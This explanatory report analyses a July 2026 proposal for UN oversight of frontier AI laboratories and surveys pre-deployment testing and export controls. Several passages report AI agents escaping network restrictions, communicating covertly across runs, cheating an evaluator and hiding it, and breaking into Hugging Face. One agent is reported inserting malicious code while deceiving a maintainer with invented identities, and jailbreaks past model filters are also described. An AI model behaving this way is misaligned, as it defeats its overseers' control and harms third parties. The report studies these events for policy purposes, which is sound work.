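# Gabriel Accascina's July 2026 proposal for UN oversight of frontier AI laboratories on the model of the IAEA

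## The essay and the UN assessment it responded to

*The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* is a short opinion essay by Gabriel Accascina, a former director at the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN, published it on 6 July 2026, as governments gathered in Geneva for the first formal session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Accascina argues that the UN studies and debates the effects of AI but has nobody present where companies build, test and release the most capable systems. He points to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors work inside nuclear facilities, as proof that an international body can do technical work within an industry. He proposes that the UN start with a small unit for evaluating AI models.

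Accascina's field is internet infrastructure, and he directed the Knowledge Management Group at UNDP. According to his author page on the internet-policy site CircleID, he created DrukNet, Bhutan's first internet service provider, and contributed in 1998 to the US government consultation that prepared the way for ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names. He writes in a personal capacity.

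The systems he has in mind are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies make them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A general-purpose model can do, or be adapted to do, a wide variety of tasks, from writing software to answering questions about health, while a narrow system does one job, such as screening eye scans. According to the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), general-purpose models first learn from human text, images and code, a stage called pre-training. The long computation in which a model learns is a training run. Afterwards the company tests the model, chooses its safeguards, and decides who may use it and when.

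Accascina borrows terms from economics for the two ends of this chain. On the supply side, companies produce, evaluate and release frontier AI. On the demand side, people and institutions receive it, use it and feel its effects.

### The Panel and the Global Dialogue

The essay appeared the week two new UN bodies came before governments together. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) has 40 experts, who assess evidence but do not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue) is a forum where states, companies and civil society discuss how to govern AI.

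Leila Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington traces the Panel to a recommendation by the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which wrote the 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity*. Governments committed to both bodies in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. The UN General Assembly then set the terms in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

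Those terms are narrow. The Assembly asked the Panel to synthesise and analyse existing research in one summary report a year, with thematic briefs as the Panel sees fit. The reports are to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Neither body's remit covers military uses of AI. The resolution does not entitle the Panel to test a model, demand documents from a company or enter a laboratory. UN News, in *AI explained*, calls the Panel's role scientific rather than regulatory.

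Members serve for three years in their personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not serve. The United Nations (2026) reported more than 2,600 candidates for the 40 seats. The members include two from the United States and two from China, the maximum allowed. One co-chair must come from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award laureate, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

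The consensus of August 2025 broke down in February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on the General Assembly's appointment of the Panel's members. The UN's press summary, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, gives the result as 117 in favour and two against, the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. In the same debate, China's representative asked the Panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack skills and equipment, as a core issue. The American representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United States was objecting to a body that reads and summarises research, which is much less intrusive than one that would examine American companies' models.

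The Panel first met in March 2026 and had about three months to write its preliminary report. It met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. It released the report on 1 July, with a central warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. The Panel's first thematic brief followed on 21 September. According to the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief is about the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI. This is clearly a supply-side matter, though the Panel took it up only after the breach had happened.

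The Global Dialogue has an even lighter mandate. The Assembly gave it up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York, to discuss international cooperation and share best practices. Its co-chairs draft a summary at the end of each session; in 2026 they were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The first session, on 6 and 7 July, covered four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI, the divides between countries, "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", and human rights. Every UN member could attend. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants.

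Secretary-General António Guterres had higher hopes for the meeting than its terms suggest. At a press conference with the Panel's co-chairs (2026) on 1 July, he said that the Global Dialogue would begin to turn the science into shared action. The meeting produced only discussion, as the Assembly had intended. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that the United States took part at working level and that Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the Panel's evidence. Participants in the discussion they summarise also pointed out that the Global Dialogue is mandated to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. The Assembly can decide the future of both the Panel and the Dialogue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, so neither is permanent yet.

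Accascina responds to the Panel's report but cites none of its findings. He could have supported his proposal with the Panel's complaint that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. He objects to the kind of work the UN does, regardless of the quality of the science.

### The argument in seven premises

PassBlue labels the piece a three-minute read, and Accascina does not number his points. Taken apart, the argument has seven premises.

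1. The UN works only on the demand side. Accascina lists the Global Digital Compact, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the recommendation on AI ethics by UNESCO (the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation), and the yearly summits of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications technology. All of it, he says, treats AI as something that arrives from elsewhere, for the UN to channel towards good ends and fit with ethical guardrails. On the supply side he finds "no meaningful UN presence at all", and he names what is missing: a multilateral body whose technical staff can examine a laboratory's work, an arrangement for evaluating training runs, and a shared system for reporting incidents across borders. The word "meaningful" leaves him a little room.

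2. Lasting arrangements are taking shape now, between laboratories and the governments that host them. Accascina sees them in bilateral deals, in export-control decisions and in private ventures such as Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing critical software. His main example was a few days old. The US Department of Commerce had let Anthropic release its most capable model to roughly a hundred American institutions, two weeks after an export-control order had taken the model offline for everyone. By his account the White House made both decisions, though people everywhere live with the consequences. Once such arrangements exist, he argues, officials will find it easier to extend them than to build a multilateral alternative. This premise supplies the urgency; without it the UN could wait and see.

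3. Two countries get safety assurance that 191 others lack. Assurance here means grounds, supplied by someone other than the maker, for believing that a system is safe enough. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) carry out pre-deployment evaluation: they test frontier models for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release, under voluntary agreements with the major laboratories. The UN has 193 member states, hence the 191. Accascina asks why the rest should go without. He takes it for granted that the testing does assure the British and the Americans, and that its benefits stop at their borders.

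4. The IAEA shows that a multilateral body can work inside an industry. The agency dates from 1957. Its safeguards, the measures by which it checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons, give it a standing technical presence in countries that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear arms. Accascina dwells on two features. The inspectors work within the facilities, and people in countries with no nuclear programme gain an assurance that their own governments could never have produced.

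5. The laboratories have reasons of their own to agree. They already submit models to voluntary testing because it earns them a credential and an answer to the charge that nobody oversees them. A multilateral evaluation would, he thinks, give them a guarantee to show to markets and governments beyond the United States and Britain, and would spare them a patchwork of national deals. Here he assumes that a company which gains from one outside evaluator will gain again from another. Against that gain the company has to set the cost of letting one more outsider near its most valuable secrets.

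6. Rivals who seemed unable to agree in 1953 had an agency by 1957. This is Accascina's answer to an objection that he raises himself: the United States and China host nearly all frontier development, and neither shows much appetite for opening its laboratories. In 1953, he replies, Washington and Moscow held nuclear technology in much the same way and an arrangement looked politically impossible. Both came to prefer being able to see into each other's programmes, and the four years that followed set the pattern for the next seventy. The comparison helps him only if Washington and Beijing could come to want the same thing from AI, and for similar reasons.

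7. A small unit created through UN80 would be enough to begin. UN80 is the UN's current reform programme, which Accascina calls "the obvious vehicle" because it is already asking what the UN Secretariat should be for. It would give a mandate to a small standing evaluation unit. The UN would assemble the unit from things it already owns, such as the International Computing Centre, which supplies information technology to UN organisations. It would then invite the laboratories to extend to the unit the voluntary agreements that they already honour in London and Washington.

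Accascina's argument depends mostly on his predictions about what companies and rival powers will accept, which he supports with one historical parallel and a reading of commercial interest. If the laboratories or their host governments refused access, the unit would have no models to evaluate. Some exaggeration about the UN's record would matter less, because the gap he describes could still be large even if the UN already did a little supply-side work.

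### What Accascina asks for

Accascina calls for oversight and evaluation, and his first step falls short of UN regulation of AI companies. He mentions regulation only when he says that a multilateral arrangement would protect the laboratories from "regulatory fragmentation". He says that no new agency is needed on the first day. His unit would have no power to license a model or stop a release, and he states no penalty for a company that declines the invitation.

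Accascina's ambitions go beyond the unit. He writes that the UN cannot exercise authority on behalf of the billions it serves while it stays away from the places where the technology's consequences originate, and that authority would involve more than a testing service. Two of the three gaps he names, the evaluation of training runs and the reporting of incidents across borders, would also remain after his first step unless the unit took them on later. Another important limit is that the unit would depend on the goodwill of companies, whereas the IAEA, by his own description, has its standing presence in countries that signed a treaty.

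In a comment under the essay, Dr Bilali Camara objected that the title was misleading, since Accascina had himself given the right answer by pointing to the IAEA, whose model works well. Camara added that the UN must also look at consequences such as the loss of jobs to robots and widening inequality. Accascina replied that the UN has a model but is not applying it to AI. In his view, the IAEA works because it deals with those who produce nuclear technology as well as with the results of its use. He granted that displacement, inequality and rights are serious and that the Global Dialogue had addressed them at length, but he worried that nobody can govern these effects well without also engaging "the design choices upstream that produce them".

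Accascina wants the UN to keep all its current work and add supply-side work. In his reply, he also promises more than his proposal could deliver at first. Developers make many of their design choices before and during training, when they pick the data and decide what behaviour to reward. An evaluator who receives a finished model shortly before release can report what those choices led to, and might persuade the company to delay or to add safeguards. To influence the choices themselves, the evaluator would need earlier and deeper access than Accascina requests.

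PassBlue labels the piece as opinion, and it contains no budget, draft legal text or staffing plan. Accascina does not say which models the unit would test or for what dangers, who would see the results, or what would happen if a model did badly. He gives a little more detail in a later essay listed by CircleID, *Who Checks the Models?*. There he proposes a UN-led evaluation system modeled on the World Health Organization's prequalification scheme, which vets medicines and vaccines so that international buyers can rely on them. He also adds an incentive missing from the July essay, proposing that governments use their purchasing power to draw the companies in.

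## Whether the UN deals only with the demand side of AI

Accascina's first premise is about where the UN is present. In his PassBlue essay, the supply side is "the places where frontier AI is produced, evaluated and released", and the demand side is where people receive AI and live with its effects. He uses the terms roughly to mean upstream and downstream: a company makes a decision in one place, and people feel the consequences somewhere else. In economics, supply and demand instead mean the quantities that sellers offer and buyers want at each price.

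Accascina's supply side is the stage at which a laboratory trains a model, tests it and decides whether to release it. The full AI supply chain is much longer. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI traces the chain from the mining of raw materials through chip manufacturing, data collection and labelling, and model training to the disposal of old hardware. At several steps, a single company has 80% or more of the world market. ASML in Europe makes the machines that print the finest chips, TSMC in East Asia makes the most advanced chips, and NVIDIA in the United States designs the chips used for AI. All three come earlier in the chain than the laboratories, so UN inspectors posted there would not be overseeing the supply side in Accascina's sense.

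Accascina's definition of the supply side includes evaluation, which usefully widens it. The British institute AISI sells no models, but its testing belongs on the supply side because it examines frontier systems before release. The supply side therefore depends more on activity than on location, and the UN could take part without owning a laboratory if a company gave it something to test.

### Cases near the line

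An incident database could belong to either the supply side or the demand side. Accascina lists shared incident reporting as missing from the supply side, but many AI incidents happen to users, such as when a criminal clones somebody's voice or a chatbot gives a patient bad advice. A database of such cases records the effects of AI. It also serves the supply side if laboratories report what goes wrong during training and testing, which outsiders would otherwise rarely learn. The Panel names two existing databases, one at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, and one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It adds that companies selling high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have to report serious incidents. Accascina's claim that there is "no shared infrastructure for incident reporting across borders" is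 therefore a little sweeping. A safer claim would be that no such system both covers all UN members and includes reports from inside the laboratories.

An open-weight model is harder to place on the supply or demand side, because anyone can download its trained parameters and change them. Suppose a hospital in Kenya fine-tunes such a model, training it further on local medical questions. The hospital received the model, so it is on the demand side, but it has also produced a new version that the original company never tested. According to the Panel, fine-tuning can weaken or remove a model's protections against misuse, and the original developer has almost no means of stopping this. The Panel also reports that developers can fine-tune even small open models until they are as persuasive as frontier ones. An evaluator at the original laboratory could examine the decision to release the weights,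 but after the release, production spreads to thousands of places beyond the few upstream sites Accascina describes.

Limits on who may buy chips affect production indirectly, since they can determine which countries are able to train a frontier model. Read literally, Accascina's definition places these limits in the supply chain, because a chip warehouse is not where frontier AI is produced, evaluated or released. However, he counts export-control decisions among the arrangements now determining how the supply side will be governed. His example was an order about access to a finished model, which fits his definition better because it governs release.

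A rule on what a model may do for children seems to belong to the demand side because it protects users, but a company has to comply with it in the laboratory. Chatbots flatter people partly because people prefer answers that agree with them, and the Panel treats this sycophancy as a danger to vulnerable users, including children. To reduce it, a company would have to change how it trains and tests the model. The Panel also reports that training after the initial stage can make a model up to 51% more persuasive, and that the instructions given to it can add another 27%. Accascina had this kind of dependence of user protection on design in mind when he replied to Camara about upstream design choices. But it also weakens his sharp division, because a UN body that writes rules to protect children is already making demands on designers, even if it cannot check whether they comply.

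All four cases depend on the difference between addressing production as a subject and being present where it happens. Accascina moves between the two without distinguishing them. His claim that all of the UN's substantive engagement is on the demand side concerns subject matter, while his claim that the supply side has "no meaningful UN presence at all" concerns access. The Panel's report is good evidence against the first claim and for the second.

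### What the Panel reports about production

The Panel devotes much of its report to how companies make and test frontier AI. It finds that the companies largely design the methods used to evaluate them. The law requires some disclosures, but government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. Drug and aircraft makers face standardised assessment by third parties. Without something similar for AI, the Panel writes, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Developers also set their own thresholds for when a model is too dangerous to release widely, and no outside body verifies these.

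The Panel also reports that the private sector made 91% of notable AI models in 2025, a figure it takes from Stanford University's AI Index. As a result, the Panel notes, many decisions about training data, access and the release of new capabilities "sit inside private firms". Institutions in the United States produced 59 of the notable models, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13. The United States also had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, which are groups of chips that work together, while China had 15% and the rest of the world 10%.

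The first set of figures covers "notable" models, a much broader category than "frontier" models, so it understates how concentrated frontier development is. The Panel says elsewhere that American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The second set covers only clusters that researchers know about. Even so, development is clearly concentrated, which both helps and complicates Accascina's proposal. A small UN unit could cover most frontier development through agreements with only a few companies, but those companies answer to two governments, and a refusal by either would leave a very large share of that development uncovered.

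The Panel also discusses a release decision of the kind Accascina writes about. It describes how Anthropic's Mythos model, within weeks of testing in the spring of 2026, found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Developers then restricted access to such models to a select group of organisations. The Panel comments on the "decisive role" that developers play in safety and governance decisions, and on the growing international importance of who gets access. However, it relied on what Anthropic and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had chosen to publish, which puts it in the same position as the government experts it describes.

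Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, doubts that the Panel describes the supply side properly. He objects that it defines AI as machine systems that perceive, learn and act, without mentioning the people who develop and train them. In his view, the Panel adapted language from the OECD and the EU's AI Act in a way that further obscures the designers' role, and governments that rely on the definition will repeat the omission. He concedes that the Panel elsewhere traces harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions", but thinks much of the report undermines this point. His criticism of the definition is fair, but it is less convincing as a verdict on the whole report, since the pages on concentration name particular companies and attribute the important decisions to private firms.

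The Panel finds more than 40 types of AI governance instrument in use, from laws to voluntary company commitments. It judges them fragmented and concentrated at the corporate level, and says their effectiveness is rarely measured. It cites a UN trade and development estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions about governing AI. Most governments, including many in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to follow the technology. The Panel says independent institutions for assessing capabilities and risks "remain embryonic".

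The Panel suggests something much milder than Accascina does. It calls structured dialogue between frontier developers, governments and scientists "critical", and says some of this already happens in venues such as the AI summits that began at Bletchley in Britain, the network of AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. It describes each of these as "thematic, partial and ad hoc". A UN-based platform, it says, is "one promising option" for making the dialogue continuous and open to every country, alongside the existing venues. It adds that bodies like the UN could play a critical role in coordinating global standards on open models. A platform for dialogue would have developers meet regularly at the UN, but it would not give UN staff access to their testing, and a company could attend every meeting without handing over any models.

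The Panel calls itself the only standing UN mechanism with a mandate for regular scientific assessment of AI's state, risks and capabilities. If so, the UN body with the most to say about frontier laboratories relies on published material and information that companies volunteer, and Accascina was right that the UN has no presence inside the laboratories.

### What the Panel may not do

One limit on how the Panel can use this knowledge is that its mandate bars it from prescribing policy. It can report that independent testing is missing, but it cannot tell governments to create a body that does it. This is presumably why it presents so much of its advice as options. In practice, the Panel does not always keep strictly to this limit. It writes, for instance, that legal incentives "are needed" for companies to develop safer systems, which most readers would take as a recommendation. But it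 has never proposed an inspectorate, and doing so would make it easy for critics to argue that it had left science for politics.

The other limit is the exclusion of military AI, which the Panel reads as also covering chemical and biological misuse insofar as it concerns the military. But many of a frontier model's abilities have both civilian and military uses. The Panel itself says that the same skill lets a defender repair a software flaw and an attacker exploit it. If a UN evaluation unit inherited this exclusion, it might be allowed to examine what a criminal could do with a model but not what an army could do. Governments might accept such a unit more readily for that reason, but it would miss some of the uses that worry them most.

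The Panel's report carries a disclaimer that its contents do not represent the views of the United Nations. Officials from the UN's technology office, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO help to staff the Panel's secretariat, but they do not direct the science, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. This independence protects the Panel from governments that dislike its conclusions. It also lets the UN publish a sharp description of the supply side without committing itself to act on that side.

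### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 tested the Panel's position in practice. OpenAI was training and evaluating AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves with software tools, on cybersecurity problems. Between May and July, according to the Panel's page on its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the agents bypassed network restrictions and communicated between runs that were supposed to stay separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and they broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face. No human directed the individual steps.

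About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal tool that OpenAI had not designed for this purpose, according to a UN News report that Global Issues carried as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack, and that OpenAI missed several chances to notice. An internal team had seen an agent using the message board as early as late May.

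OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that the incident was driven mainly by a highly capable research model that it used only internally. Another company therefore suffered the effects before any release, whereas the usual picture of AI risk has them following one. This is also a problem for Accascina's proposal, because his unit would test models on their way to release and might never see one kept for internal research. The weakness also lay partly in OpenAI's testing environment, which an outside evaluator who received only the model would not see. The Panel had made a related point in July when it wrote that evaluators must examine the whole deployed system, including its tools and surroundings.

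Everything the public knows about the incident was disclosed voluntarily. OpenAI gave access to two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Platformer reports that they had six days, spread over July and August, and points out that OpenAI was under no obligation to make this level of detail public. Their 91-page report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is limited, as its title suggests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* noted in advance that the review would answer a specific set of questions and would not comprehensively investigate root causes, as METR itself had made clear. Jackson and Ford found the limits of the investigation more frightening than the details of the hack.

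The Panel used this material in its brief, which it published on 21 September, less than four weeks after METR's report. That was quick for a body of part-time experts. The brief lists its sources as disclosures by both companies, METR's investigation and wider research. It did several things that a company's own account could not do as credibly. The Panel discussed the incident alongside other research on how training can produce unwanted goals, for example through reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its trainers never intended. It defined loss of control as people no longer being able to count on steering an autonomous AI system, limiting what it does or shutting it down. It also distinguished what had happened from what might happen with more capable agents.

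The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could not do an investigator's work, because it had no right to demand OpenAI's records and so no independent way to check whether the disclosures were complete. It offers no estimate of how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might occur. The Panel says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity was neglected. Its most serious conclusion, in the accompanying press release, is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and knowingly break safety instructions. That conclusion is also the hardest to test from outside, though other studies lend it some support, as the Panel says. To decide how much each explanation contributed in this case, an investigator would want to see how OpenAI had trained and rewarded the model and who had approved the test environment, and would need time to rerun parts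 of the experiment.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the Panel picked the wrong explanation and that the system did what its makers had built it to do. They say OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few norms, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They object to the Panel's description of agents "willingly" making sacrifices for the group, because they regard the agents' written reasoning as plausible text, not evidence of intention. They would have preferred the Panel to start from liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one causes. The Panel does discuss liability in its brief, but it points out that causation can be hard to prove and that losses can be too large for one company to bear.

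Part of this disagreement is about emphasis. The Panel states that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for behaviour that follows from "deliberate corporate choices", which is close to what Tucker and colleagues say. But there is also a substantive dispute. If better security and ordinary liability would have prevented the break-in, national courts and regulators could deal with most such cases, and the argument for an international technical body is weaker. If training itself produces goals that nobody chose, fixing one company's test environment will not be enough, and outsiders need to examine training. In both cases the evidence is in the laboratory, which helps Accascina's case considerably but does not establish that the inspectors should work for the UN.

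The Panel does give one argument for an international role, which is that failures can cross company and national borders, and no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. OpenAI learns from its own failures, and a national institute learns from what its partner companies tell it. A shared system would let an unusual event at one laboratory serve as a warning to the rest. Accascina had found this kind of incident reporting missing in July, and the Panel now had a concrete case for it. In keeping with its mandate, the Panel made no recommendations, but it reviewed approaches from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers.

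### From description to demands

The brief came out as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. In it, the Panel suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security as well as corporate governance. The UN was founded on collective security, the principle that a threat to one state concerns all states. A few days earlier, a candidate to succeed Guterres had already called for AI to be regulated similarly to nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

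Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* that Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, called on 23 September for governments to license frontier AI as they do nuclear power. A licence would require developers to get permission before they act, which is far more than Accascina requested and more than the Panel could have recommended as a body. In July Bengio had declined to recommend policies for fear of politicising the Panel's evidence. By September he was considerably more willing to do so at the UN, although the Panel's mandate had not changed.

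Guterres went further on 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, where he asked for a multilateral framework with independent oversight within a year. The next day he told the Security Council that countries need common methods to evaluate and verify the risks of AI. Both requests concern the supply side in Accascina's sense, because evaluating a frontier model's risks requires testing the model, and verifying them requires checking what the developer reports.

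Calls for common testing methods and independent oversight do not amount to Accascina's proposal. National institutes could adopt common methods and continue to do their own testing, with the UN only publishing the methods. Independent oversight could mean a UN body or private auditors accredited by governments. Only a UN body would fill the gap as Accascina describes it. Earlier plans for an international AI agency had already covered this whole range. A Secretary-General cannot create such a body just by asking for it. Governments would have to agree on its mandate and fund it, and the companies or their host states would have to grant access.

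The timing is also poor. The deadline, a year from the Bridgetown speech, falls in late November 2027, and the only session of the Global Dialogue scheduled before then is in New York in May. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and his successor will inherit the deadline but may not share his enthusiasm for it. Two weeks before the summit, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) argued in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the choice of successor was critical for AI governance.

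Accascina was wrong to say in July that all of the UN's substantive work concerned the receiving end of AI, because that month a UN-created panel gave governments a detailed account of who builds frontier AI and how little outsiders can check. His more important, qualified claim was correct, since the UN had no meaningful presence where companies produce, evaluate and release these systems. By early December the broader claim had become much harder to defend. The Panel had analysed a failure inside a laboratory, its co-chair had called for licensing, and the Secretary-General was asking for independent oversight. The claim about presence still largely held. When the agents broke into Hugging Face, the outsiders OpenAI admitted came from two private research groups, and the UN's experts read what those groups wrote.

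## Who tests frontier models before release, and who benefits

Accascina's third premise is that two countries have an assurance of safety that 191 others lack. This assurance comes from the work of AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw a model that both governments had already tested, which makes it harder to say how much assurance the tests provided.

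### How a test before release works

No law obliges AI companies to sign the agreements under which their models are evaluated. CAISI is part of NIST, the standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). In Britain, the AI Security Institute began testing models before release after companies agreed to it at the Bletchley summit in 2023. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July that the institute now gets early access to the main frontier models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI (eWeek, *UK Weighs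 Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026).

The company then gives the testers the model. Developers frequently supply CAISI with versions whose protections they have reduced or removed. A normal version might refuse to plan a cyberattack, and testers would then learn little about how much it could help someone who got past the refusal. Some of the work takes place in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies contribute through the TRAINS Taskforce. Testers also try to defeat the protections. AISI, the US government, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total doing this before Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

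The tests concentrate on a few areas. techUK (2024), the British technology industry's trade association, lists misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems and the strength of a model's protections. The AI Safety Institute, as AISI called itself until February 2025, wanted to measure how much more a malicious person could do with a model than without one. It also planned to test whether models could act as agents, making longer plans and using tools such as a web browser. When it examined publicly available models in April 2024, it got past their protections with even basic jailbreaks, which are prompts written for that purpose. Two years later, Anthropic reported that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. That is a large improvement, though Anthropic sells the model it was reporting on.

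AISI published the results of cyber tests it ran in July 2026 on two models that had already reached some customers, using a method similar to pre-deployment testing. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the companies' cyber filters to measure the models' full abilities. eWeek reports that AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs over four days, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no resulting harm. The figures are a poor guide to ordinary use, where the filters are on, but a company's customers might never learn of such behaviour without an outside tester.

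Most results get much less publicity. According to techUK, AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and publishes only selected results. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that remain unreleased. NIST's description of the agreements' benefits mentions shared information, "voluntary product improvements" and a clear understanding within government of what AI can do, but not publication. The public learned from the model's seller, Anthropic, that CAISI's researchers considered Fable 5's protections extraordinarily strong (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

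Neither institute can stop a release. The UK government says AISI's work helps companies strengthen their models' protections and consider risk when deciding on deployment, so the companies still make that decision. Narayan has defended this voluntary system without ruling out a law.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The episode behind Accascina's essay began in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to the members of Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software before attackers gained similar tools. Anthropic named Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reports that the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic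 Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing a Financial Times report, describes these as countries friendly to the United States, such as France, India and Japan.

On the same day, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told security agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which systems counted as "covered frontier models". The agencies were also to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its release to "other trusted partners", which may come well before its public release. Officials would therefore see a model before the members of a programme like Glasswing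 did. Trump also stated that nothing in this part of the order authorised a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strict filters, which passed requests about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and only a few Glasswing partners received it.

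On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls on both models. The company needed a licence to export them or give any foreign person access, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

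The government acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor. In its own tests, weaker models, including one from China, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. If that is right, the order kept very little from attackers. But Anthropic had a lot of money at stake and the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot easily tell who is right.

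Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal basis plausible but untested. The government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model, and it is unclear whether using a model remotely counts as an export. American law has not traditionally treated foreigners' use of online software as one. He points out that the letter set no standard that Anthropic could have met in advance. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* adds that the decision rested on no formal test or agreed threshold. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, notes that Britain and the United States had both reviewed Fable 5 before release, and that the model went offline within a day of a company's complaint.

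The government relented in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing earlier that month. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users worldwide regained access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised the American government earlier access to important models, a share of its computing power for testing, and staff to work with the government's evaluators.

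### Accascina's version of these events

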